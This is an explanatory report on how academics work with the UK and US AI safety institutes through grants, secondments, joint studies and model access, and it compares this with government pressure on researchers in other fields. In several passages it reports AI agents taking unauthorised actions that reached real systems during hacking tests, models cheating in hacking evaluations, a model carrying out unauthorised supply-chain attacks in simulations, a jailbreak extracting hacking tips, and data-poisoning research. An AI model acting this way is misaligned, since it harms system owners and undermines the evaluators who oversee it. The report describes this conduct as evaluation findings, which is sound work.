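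AISI is not known to have used any of these powers against a researcher, but this is weak evidence of restraint. The government announced the first projects only in February 2026, so few have had time to produce an unwelcome result. AISI also would not have to announce that it had changed a milestone or ended a grant early.

Officials can also influence researchers without using the contract. Fox (2022), in *Scientists must be free to communicate without politicians' spin*, describes government press teams exerting increasing control over news of university research that the state has commissioned or indirectly funded. No clause in DSIT's terms requires an academic to delay an announcement when a press officer asks, but she might still agree if the same department was about to review her grant.

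## Academics on loan to the institutes' testing teams

Academics with AISI grants stay at their universities and deal with the government through a contract. Those who go to work inside an institute can help test unreleased models, but they take on many of the duties of a government employee. People often call all such moves secondments, but several of the best-known academics in the institutes do not appear to have been seconded, and some did not test models.

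### Five ways to work inside an institute

In a secondment, the university remains the academic's employer. She could also split her week between two jobs, take leave from the university to work for the government, or give up her post for a fixed-term government contract. The United States has its own legal route, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities lend staff to federal agencies. Individual contracts vary, but these are the usual terms:

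| Arrangement | Who pays | Who manages the work | Who owns the results | What the academic returns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The university, often with repayment from the institute | The institute | Depends on the secondment agreement | Her university post |
| Part-time joint appointment | Each employer, for its share of her time | Each employer, for its share | Each employer, for its share | A university post she never left |
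| Leave of absence | The institute, the university or both | The institute | Usually the government | Her university post, if she returns on time |
| Fixed-term hire | The institute | The institute | The government | Nothing guaranteed |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The university, the agency or both | The agency | Depends on the written agreement | The same post or a comparable one |

Ownership of the work causes the most trouble in a joint appointment. A professor might think of a new test at the university on Friday and try it on an unreleased model at the institute on Monday, and both employers could then claim it. NIST presumes that the government has rights in inventions its staff make during working hours or with government equipment. According to *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, agreements under the American Act usually limit, where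 relevant, how participants may use their data and research during and after the assignment. An academic who wants to continue the work at her university should settle these points before she starts at the institute.

No figure exists for the number of academics on loan to either institute. The AI Security Institute says only that its technical staff have experience in industry, universities and nonprofits. NIST as a whole, including its physics laboratories, had about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs in December 2024, slightly more than its 3,400 employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). GAO found that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used the 1970 Act, and the office rejected GAO's recommendation to collect complete data.

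### Loans to the US institute

The Act protects an academic's career well. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), an assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The agency and the university sign an agreement, which should promise the academic her old job or a comparable one. Either side can end the assignment at any time, preferably with 30 days' notice and written reasons.

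An academic "on detail" to an agency remains a university employee for most purposes, while one with a temporary appointment becomes a federal employee until it ends. Either can lead a project but cannot give federal staff their annual performance ratings. The agency normally directs the academic's work. According to the University of Michigan's policy on such loans, *Federal Intergovernmental Personnel Agreements*, the agency typically supervises all of the work and reimburses the university.

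Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, joined the US institute as a senior adviser in April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* said he would be on public service leave. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) described himself as "loaned by Stanford" and joked that one of his chief qualifications was costing the government nothing. He used his sabbatical, and a Stanford programme for academics in public service helped make the leave possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor to the U.S. AI* (2024). Reich mentioned a law that lets outside bodies pay for people to become full-time federal employees. He did not name the law, but it sounds like the 1970 Act.

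Adam Russell's status is clearer. He was running the AI division of the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California when he became the US institute's chief vision officer, and his profile, ISI's *Adam Russell*, confirms that he served under the Act. He had already done so from the University of Maryland, to help launch a federal health research agency, and he is now on another assignment, at the National Science Foundation. Before these assignments, he spent about a decade managing research programmes for the intelligence services and the Defense Department.

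Reich handled relations with civil society, and Russell worked on the institute's strategy; neither man's job was to test models. Paul Christiano, who designed and ran the tests, had founded a nonprofit.

The American institute had good reason to want free staff. Reich said that Congress had never authorised or funded it and that the Commerce Department paid for the team with "couch change". Even in 2026, its successor was due to receive only about $10 million, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

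But few universities can afford to lend a professor for free. NASA officials told GAO that some universities had no money to share the cost of an assignment. The four agencies GAO studied found most participants through existing relationships, without advertising. An institute that relies on free loans of staff and personal contacts will tend to recruit from rich, well-connected universities.

### Joint roles and doctoral students in Britain

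AISI grew out of a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose first research director was Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford. When the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced his appointment, it said he would keep his post as associate professor. That suggests a joint role, although the announcement did not specify who would pay him or how he would divide his time. The announcement used the word "secondment" only for two founders of a nonprofit, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang.

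The AI Security Institute's staff page *Yarin Gal* still listed Gal as research director after the institute changed its name in 2025. AISI's current leadership summary does not mention him, so he may since have left the role.

Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, became a research director at AISI in January 2024 (Wadham College, *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*, 2024). He joined to lead the work on AI's effects on society, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), a progress report by the institute's chair. His University of Oxford profile, *Christopher Summerfield*, lists him as a professor, the holder of a Wellcome Trust research award and an AISI research director, and describes his Oxford group's current work. He too seems to hold both roles, and no public notice describes him as a secondee.

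David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, had a looser connection to the Taskforce, which said he would be "working with" it while it planned its research. Computer Weekly called the role consultative. In February 2024, Hogarth reported that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months.

Some doctoral students have worked for or advised the government. Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his PhD in April 2023 to join the technology department, where he was the only frontier AI researcher when the Taskforce's chair arrived that June. He left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Benjamin Bucknall, a doctoral student at Oxford, was until recently a technical adviser to AISI, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

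Xander Davies kept studying while working at AISI. MATS's *Xander Davies* describes him as a member of AISI's technical staff, the leader of its red-teaming group and an Oxford PhD student supervised by Gal. He therefore appears to be a government employee who is also a student, rather than someone on loan from Oxford. An American university could not lend a student like him under the 1970 Act if his only university job were a research or teaching assistantship, because the Act's rules exclude those posts.

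Davies's two roles may have been awkward to combine, because Gal has been both his academic supervisor and a research director at his employer. A student who falls out with a manager can usually turn to his supervisor for support, unless the two are the same person or close colleagues. Nothing suggests a problem in this case, and a supervisor who knows the institute can help a student turn work done there into a thesis. A university could reduce the risk by appointing a second supervisor with no role in AISI.

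Geoffrey Irving, the third research director alongside Gal and Summerfield, was hired directly rather than lent by a university. He had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he "took a job in the government".

### The rules that bind people inside

The AI Security Institute (AISI) refers applicants to the Civil Service Code in its job advertisements, such as the *Expression of Interest* for its red team. The Code requires civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and to serve the elected government whatever its politics. They may not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. Academics on secondment remain employees of their universities, but departments normally require them to follow the Code too.

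The Code gives scientists some protection. It requires civil servants to base their advice on evidence and not to ignore inconvenient facts, and those whose managers ask them to breach it can complain to the Civil Service Commission. This protects honest advice to ministers but does not entitle scientists to tell the public what they advised.

Limits on political speech depend on rank. Senior civil servants, and usually those in the grades just below them, cannot speak publicly on matters of national political controversy. That could include whether the government should slow down AI development, a question many academics in this field want to discuss. More junior staff have greater freedom. AISI advertises jobs by its own pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000 a year, so applicants may need to ask which restrictions apply to a post.

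The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to officials and government contractors whether or not they have signed anything. It criminalises certain damaging disclosures about intelligence, defence or international relations, and allows no public interest defence. Most AI research falls outside those subjects, but joint work with the intelligence agencies could fall within them. Everyone who joins AISI must pass basic security checks. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some roles need higher clearance.

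US law treats academics on loan as federal employees for many ethics rules. OPM warns them not to disclose confidential information, lobby with federal money or solicit political contributions. Federal employees can generally express political opinions in their own time but cannot campaign at work. After an assignment, a participant may not try to influence officials on someone else's behalf in a specific case she worked on, such as a contract dispute. This rule does not stop a professor from writing an article that criticises the institute. Energy Department officials told GAO that some candidates had turned down assignments because of such limits.

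Conflicts of interest can involve a university as well as a company. American criminal law bars an academic on loan from taking part in any matter in which her university has a financial interest. In Britain, the Taskforce promised that all its appointments would follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the rules on outside jobs after government service. AISI gave one of its Systemic AI Safety Grants to an Oxford team while Summerfield was a research director. There is no sign that he helped choose the team, but AISI could remove any doubt by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

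Academics working inside an institute also have to keep the companies' secrets. Even if they never sign a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, they cannot publish what they learn about an unreleased model unless the institute's agreement with the developer allows it. Reich said that the US institute's agreements with developers set out when it could share information about its tests.

### What changes before, during and after the loan

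A tenured professor who has not yet joined an institute can choose her questions and methods, publish her results and criticise anyone, but she lacks access. If she hopes for an invitation, she may already avoid criticising the institute, especially where officials recruit through personal contacts. Unlike a rejected grant applicant, who at least knows that she applied, a critic who is never invited has no decision to challenge.

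An academic on loan to AISI can use its pre-release models and computing power and consult its national security specialists. The Star reports that Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team shares its findings with the companies so they can fix the problems. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the companies train their leading models.

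An academic on loan has less choice of questions, because the institute decides which models and risks need attention. AISI promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure", and it probably gives its experts considerable freedom over methods, since it hires them to design tests. It also offers opportunities to publish. But The Star reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so an academic may spend a year on work she can never show to a journal or a promotion committee. She also can't go to the press if she thinks the institute is testing the wrong thing, though she can tell her managers.

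If an institute loses its funding, a professor on loan is safer than most of her colleagues because she can go back to her university job. In early 2025 Reich worried that the Trump administration's cuts to probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires, might cripple the US institute by accident. He had already left and had a Stanford chair to return to, but someone on a fixed-term contract would have had to look for work.

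After the loan, the professor is again free to choose her own questions and criticise the government, but she loses her access to unreleased models. If she had found a way to make one of them explain how to build a weapon, she could not publish the finding without permission. If she then tried the same attack on the public version, the institute might object that she was using official information. She is free to use her general skill in designing attacks, but it is hard to separate that skill from the confidential information she learned. Before leaving, she should ask for a written list of the methods and results she may reuse.

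### Where people went, and what universities got back

Reich left in January 2025 because he was unsure about the institute's future and wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on his own projects. Within two months he spoke to AI safety researchers about the institute's work. He called the companies' red-teaming "preposterously immature" and the administration's approach to job cuts "blunt force". Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich* lists him as a Stanford professor again. His students can now learn from someone who has seen how a government negotiates access to models, which is hard to learn from published papers.

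Krueger spent some months with the Taskforce. He has since moved to the Université de Montréal, where he combines technical research with public advocacy about the risk of human extinction from AI, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*.

Irving left AISI to help found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched as Sequent. The other founders include two of his colleagues on AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and researchers from another nonprofit, Timaeus. They plan to develop theories that could justify confidence in an AI system before anyone builds it, and to automate much of the research. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

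The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" if alignment turns out to be very difficult. They did not discuss independence from government. They expect that they may need strong security before a company will share its newest models, and that sometimes the company will not be free to decide who gets them. Even AISI's former chief scientist could not assume that he would keep his access after leaving.

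The move probably hurt AISI's grant-holders too. Irving's team ran the Alignment Project, so some academics may have lost the officials who understood their research best. The expertise does not return to a university either. Daniel Murfet, one of the founders, had already given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits it may make things harder for them by recruiting the experienced researchers who could lead other groups. Universities will still have to train most newcomers, with fewer senior specialists to teach them.

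These careers are some evidence against the fear that government service makes people permanently timid. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before*, Irving now argues publicly that governments should slow the race to superintelligence, and he complains that the heads of AI companies want only steps they would all take together. But he and Reich have mostly criticised companies and government policy, and neither man's account of his time inside contains much criticism of the institute. People who left with complaints and kept quiet would also not appear in the public record, so a few outspoken leavers cannot show how common it is to be reluctant to speak.

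The loss of outside critics while academics serve is more certain. Few people can judge whether a test of a frontier model is sound, and each one who joins AISI can no longer do so as an outsider. Oxford alone has supplied two research directors and the student who leads the red team. Unlike a two-year loan, a joint appointment with no end date can remove a critic indefinitely. When a professor with a joint appointment comments on AI policy under her university title, readers may take her for an independent academic, so she should also mention her government role.

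## What universities gain from joint research and testing

Academics can run joint studies with a government institute from their universities, without joining its staff, and share the design, data and authorship with government researchers. Such studies have given academics money, computing power and expert colleagues, but apparently not access to unreleased models.

### The academic engagement programme

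AISI set up its academic engagement programme while it was still the AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes three early projects. Sergey Levine at Berkeley worked with the institute on making AI models less deceptive. Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon worked on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge or abilities from a model after training. Researchers at Oxford helped AISI survey what unlearning could contribute to AI safety.

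Applicants sent a CV, a publication list and a 500-word proposal. AISI wanted work on safeguards, the science of testing, or "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. Applicants then revised their ideas with AISI staff, and both sides had to agree on the topic. Projects usually lasted four to six months. AISI decided case by case whether to offer funding or computing power, so some universities may have had to cover their own costs. Academics at those universities had less to lose by disagreeing with the institute.

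AISI promised to make the results public through joint papers, open code, public data sets or competitions. This is a stronger commitment than the one in the Alignment Project's grant template, which allows researchers to publish but does not require it. However, AISI's promise appears on a web page and is not a contract. A joint paper also needs the agreement of all its authors, so an AISI researcher who disliked a result could at least delay its publication.

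The institute also ran workshops at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference, and turned the discussions into a "problem book" of open questions in AI security. It used those questions to help set its priorities for later collaborations, which gave outsiders some influence over the research agenda before anyone applied.

AISI told academics that their research could feed into its testing of real models. It did not list access to unreleased models among the benefits, so academics could contribute a method without being able to use it on those models themselves.

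### The persuasion experiments

The best-documented joint study, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured how well AI chatbots can change people's political opinions. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes it as a joint study by the Oxford Internet Institute and AISI, with other authors from the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT.

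*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers recruited participants between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statement again.

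The team used 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and 707 political positions balanced between left and right. It instructed each model to argue for a position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The team measured the effect as the difference in average final ratings between the persuaded group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across all conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points.

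Random assignment let the team measure how much each feature of a conversation added:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
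| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The team trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to choose replies. The first model produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With the reward model, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a hostile government could therefore persuade people effectively without a leading company's model.

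The results also went against a common fear about "microtargeting", the tailoring of political messages to individuals, since personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The number of factual claims mattered more, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

Those claims were not always true. The team rated 466,769 claims using an AI system that it validated against professional fact-checkers, and judged 81% of them accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to emphasise facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and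 turn to weaker material.

The team estimated that a system with all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

These effects come from paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people may do for nine minutes in ordinary life. The sample did not represent the whole country, although weighting it by age, sex and education barely changed the results. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect. A change in someone's rating does not necessarily change what they do, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this and found sizable effects on political behaviour too.

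### What the persuasion study needed from government

Government money and computing power probably made the study possible at this scale. The funders were DSIT and the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that supported Ben Tappin's fellowship. The team used Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer that the University of Bristol runs with government funding. The paper doesn't break down the costs, but few university groups could easily pay nearly 77,000 participants and train open models with up to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

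The researchers downloaded the open models and used the closed ones largely as their developers supplied them. They trained the reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets outside users adapt a model to a task. The study did not depend on privileged access to models, so a university with enough money could have run a similar one without AISI.

The academics had a substantial role. Five of the ten authors list an AISI affiliation, and two of those five also list Oxford. Three of the five people who designed the experiments, Tappin, Luke Hewitt and David Rand, had no AISI affiliation. Tappin and Hewitt analysed the data with Kobi Hackenburg, who worked at both AISI and Oxford. Hackenburg, Tappin and Helen Margetts of Oxford had already published research with others on persuasion by single AI-written messages, so they did not need AISI to introduce them to the subject.

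Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT approved the research, as did a research assurance board at AISI. The university committees were particularly important because a government institute was studying how to change citizens' political opinions. Even if the study was meant to protect voters, its results could also help a government persuade them. A university committee can object to such a study without answering to ministers.

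The team registered its plans publicly before each experiment, which makes it harder for a sponsor or the researchers to change the analysis after seeing the results. The researchers released the combined data and the analysis code but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Outsiders can therefore rerun the statistics, but they cannot read the conversations and judge the claims for themselves.

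Readers can also compare the published paper with the July 2025 preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The main findings are the same, and both versions include criticism of named products. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for the much older GPT-3.5. Neither OpenAI nor the British government had that result removed between July and December.

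### Other joint studies and shared software

In October 2025, AISI published work with the AI developer Anthropic and academics at the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave later. The results suggested that these attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Anthropic could contribute practical knowledge of how companies train models, which most academics lack. But a developer that takes part in a study can influence its questions and wording, so this work was less independent of industry than the persuasion study, which had no authors from an AI company.

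AISI has mostly run its joint tests of particular models with other governments. In late 2024, it and the US institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI mentions no university partner in its summaries of these tests.

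Universities can get AISI's testing software far more easily than its models. The institute released Inspect in 2024 to help "a wide range of groups" build tests, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Inspect handles the routine parts of an experiment, such as giving a model its instructions and tools, running long conversations and having another model score the answers. A doctoral student can write a test once in Inspect, run it on several models and publish the code so that other groups can repeat the test.

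AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests and tools for keeping AI agents inside a closed environment. In June 2026 it released more of the software behind its own evaluations. Anyone can download these tools, so there is no reliable count of the university groups that use them. This form of help is the least likely to compromise academics, because they sign no grant agreement and the government cannot take back a copy they have downloaded. However, the software does not come with a frontier model to test.

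### How far access to unreleased models travels

Developers share unreleased models with the government institutes under voluntary arrangements. Before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the British institute early access. The US institute relied on its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that it would also work with its British counterpart to give the companies safety feedback. The British institute has since expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind and begun one with Microsoft.

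In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the US government to see the most advanced models before release. The order allows access up to 30 days in advance, according to Lawfare, a site that covers national security law. *AI brief August 2026* (2026), by the law firm TLT, says that the US framework and AISI were both giving their governments an early look at new models.

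The US government can also take access away. Ten days after the order, it issued a directive barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not easily comply, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Users in allied countries had no access until 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. On its face, the directive covered a foreign doctoral student at an American university as well as a professor in Britain.

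Once a developer agrees to share its models, the institute chooses which to test. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says the institute selects models by their estimated risk, based partly on how much computing power went into training them and how widely available they will be. Government testers can get deeper access than ordinary customers. In some hacking tests, for example, AISI uses models with some safety filters switched off.

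Academics outside government do not appear to get access to unreleased models through the institutes. The terms that AISI and NIST have published for research grants, the consortium and outside collaborations do not entitle academics to use these models. No grant-holder, consortium member or outside collaborator is publicly known to have received one through an institute, although a confidential arrangement is possible. Academics on loan to an institute do get access, as members of the government's team. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute's mission as giving governments evidence about safety. The institute had no similar duty to supply universities with models.

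The institutes decide what to publish from these tests, within the limits of their agreements with the developers. Universities have no say in either.

Protecting the developer's commercial secrets and avoiding accidents are good reasons not to give every qualified professor access to an unreleased model. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 hacking tests over four days using agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions and reached real systems outside the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no resulting harm.

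The institute had meant the agents to attack only a simulated network, but it had also connected them to the internet. OpenAI says in its account of the tests that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use that connection, and that AISI identified this as a possible cause. If a specialist government team can lose control of a test in this way, a university laboratory would need strong protections before running one. That is a reason for academics to work in a secure facility, but it does not justify excluding them altogether.

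Academics can ask AI companies directly for access to their models, but they may not get much. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that their voluntary schemes varied and often did too little to support public-interest research. Joint work with AISI can make up for a shortage of money or staff, but it leaves the problem of access largely unsolved.

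### The objection that AISI depends on the companies

One objection is that an institute that relies on the companies' goodwill cannot give academics independence that it lacks itself. *Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested. When companies did cooperate, they usually let testers send questions to a model but not examine its training data.

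The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that a company could pull a "bait-and-switch" by letting AISI test one version of a model and then selling another, since even small changes can alter a model's behaviour. People who design evaluations told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that current methods suited companies better than regulators or the public. AISI had no power to block a model's release, whatever it found.

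If a paper that AISI wrote with academics angered a developer, the company could take longer to give AISI its next model, without confronting the academics or their universities. AISI would then have a reason to choose a less troublesome partner. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be very hard for an outsider to detect.

Later critics have made similar points about AISI's powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI would need legislation to compel companies to share their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such powers among ten gaps in British AI policy, along with the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Ritchie adds in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI could identify a serious risk and still have no power to act on it.

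In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues against making AISI a regulator, warning that this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies might well share less with testers who could punish them.

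A separate regulator would avoid much of that problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed one in July 2026, with powers to compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This division seems better, because AISI could keep investigating models while the regulator enforced the law.

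A law that gave a regulator or AISI access to companies' models would make the government less dependent on the companies, but academics would still depend on the government. To change that, Parliament would have to give qualified researchers their own right of access.

British law also has limited reach over American and Chinese developers, as the Commons committee acknowledged. A company could face a British order to share a model and an American order to withhold it. Oxford researchers told MPs in July 2026 that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The White House's intervention against AISI two months later supported their warning.

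### Findings that developers did not want to hear

The best evidence in AISI's favour is that it has published findings developers would probably have preferred to keep quiet. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model OpenAI had ever made widely available. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts.

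AISI published this during the 17 days when the White House's request had put its access to new models in doubt. An institute that put good relations with OpenAI above everything else could have waited. The finding still came more than three weeks after the launch, too late to give OpenAI a reason to delay the release or to help customers decide whether to start using Astra.

There were other cases besides Astra. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* on the July accident revealed failures by two leading developers' models and problems with AISI's own tests. OpenAI attributed two of the 19 unauthorised actions to its model, which leaves 17 for Anthropic's. In October, AISI published a further investigation into Mythos 5's behaviour.

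This record counts against the view that AISI publishes only what the companies like. But outsiders see only what AISI releases, so they cannot tell how often it has withheld, delayed or softened a damaging result. Criticism of a model already on sale is also easier to publish than a finding based on a developer's confidential information.

University researchers can make AISI's published findings more credible by repeating its tests on public models with its open software. Getting the same result makes it harder for a developer to blame AISI's methods, while a different result shows the public that the original finding may depend on how AISI ran the test. These checks are limited because researchers usually can't turn off a closed model's safety filters.

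Calling AISI "independent" can obscure its ties to government. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described it as one of two "independent testing firms", although it is part of the British state. When AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI, Jade Leung, who was also advising the Prime Minister, stressed "the importance of independent evaluation", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's findings about Astra and Mythos 5 tested its independence from companies but did not test its independence from ministers.

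## What other fields show about government pressure on researchers

AISI's grants and NIST's new rules are too recent to show how often officials pressure academics over unwelcome results. Public health, ecology and British social policy have a longer record, and researchers in those fields have counted cases of suppression. Since 2025, American judges have also examined the mass cancellation of research grants.

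### How often researchers report pressure

In August 2006 Yazahmeidi and Holman, of the University of Western Australia, surveyed a random sample of public health academics at 17 Australian universities about the previous five and a half years. They received 302 replies, a response rate of 46%. They used the term *suppression event* for a government agency's interference with potentially embarrassing research of legitimate public interest. According to a blog post, *Government attempts to suppress health research information* (2008), this covered preventing, obstructing, defunding or sanitising the work.

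Of the 302 respondents, 64 (21%) said governments had tried to suppress their own research. According to Holman's *An end to suppressing public health information* (2008), governments mostly toned down the results or delayed or banned publication, and they succeeded in 87% of cases. In nearly half the cases, the researchers believed officials had targeted the work because it exposed failings in health services.

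The agencies sometimes put pressure on researchers without funding the research. Some controlled data that the academics needed and attached conditions to it. In other cases, the research team included government employees, and their employer restricted what they could do.

More than half the sample did not reply, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The survey also relied on the researchers' memories and their own views of why officials had acted. A reader of Crikey, an Australian news site, objected that some of the delay was ordinary procedure, since contract research often has to wait for official approval. That is a fair point about motive, but the reader acknowledged that the wait can make a paper unpublishable.

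In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers about individual trials. They selected 208 trials from Cochrane reviews, which pool the published evidence on a health question. The trials tested ways to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking or substance use. Researchers from 104 of the trials replied, from several continents. They answered seven questions about what the funder had done, and McCrabb's team counted "a little" as well as "substantially" as pressure.

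Eighteen of the 98 authors who answered these questions (18%) reported at least one kind of pressure. Some reported several:

| What the funder did | Government body with other main duties | Dedicated research agency | Mixed or unknown funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed reluctance to publish "unfavourable" results | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Delayed reporting until a better time | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Asked for different conclusions | 3 | 1 | 2 |
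| Asked the author to leave out findings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Discouraged presenting results to interested groups | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tried to discredit members of the team | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Demanded changes to methods or analysis | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AISI resembles the funders in the first column, and UKRI resembles the dedicated research agencies in the second. Authors reported pressure in 28% of trials funded by the first group and 19% of those funded by the second, but the samples are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

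Nobody with company or charity funding reported pressure. That is weak evidence in the companies' favour because, judging by the percentages, companies, charities and mixed funders together paid for only about 30 of the trials.

The true rate could be much higher or lower than 18%. It would be 9% if none of the authors who didn't reply had experienced pressure, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb's team could find only published trials, so they would have missed any that a funder had suppressed entirely. Some authors were also recalling events from a decade earlier. On the other hand, the team did not ask what "reluctance" meant, so the most common complaint may include cases where officials expressed reservations but let the paper go ahead.

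Scientists who work for a government seem to face more pressure than those at universities. McCrabb and colleagues cite a survey of Australian ecologists in which 34% of government respondents, 30% of those in industry and 5% of those at universities reported suppression. The organisers recruited partly through advertising, according to The Conversation's *Research reveals shocking detail on how Australia’s environmental scientists are being silenced*. Advertising tends to attract people who have experienced suppression, so each figure is doubtful, but this does not obviously explain the gap between government and university scientists. Some respondents had censored themselves because they feared for their careers or funding.

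In a Canadian survey that McCrabb's team also cite, 24% of federal scientists said that in the previous five years someone had asked them to exclude findings from a report. More than a third said their employer had prevented them from answering media enquiries in their own field. Their position as government employees is closer to that of academics on loan to AISI than to that of its grant-holders.

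### How one researcher removed a veto

Researchers can sometimes prevent the problem by refusing the contract. In 2012 an Australian state agency offered Kypros Kypri, one of McCrabb's co-authors, less than A$50,000 to test an alcohol screening programme in a hospital. Kypri (2015) recounts in *Suppression clauses in university health research* that the draft contract gave the agency ownership of the results, a veto over publication and the right to end the project at any time.

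Kypri objected to all three terms. The agency replied that he could give up the grant if he did not like them. His university's legal office called the document "a nice clear contract", and Kypri thought it would have signed if he had not complained. After months of emails and phone calls, the agency accepted joint ownership, replaced its veto with 28 days' notice of publication and dropped the termination clause, which it said it had left in by mistake.

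He could hold out because nobody's salary depended on the money and the study was uncontroversial. A junior researcher with a finding that might embarrass a minister would have had much less bargaining power. But the case shows that a university's lawyers may not protect academic freedom unless a researcher asks them to, and that a "standard" contract can change.

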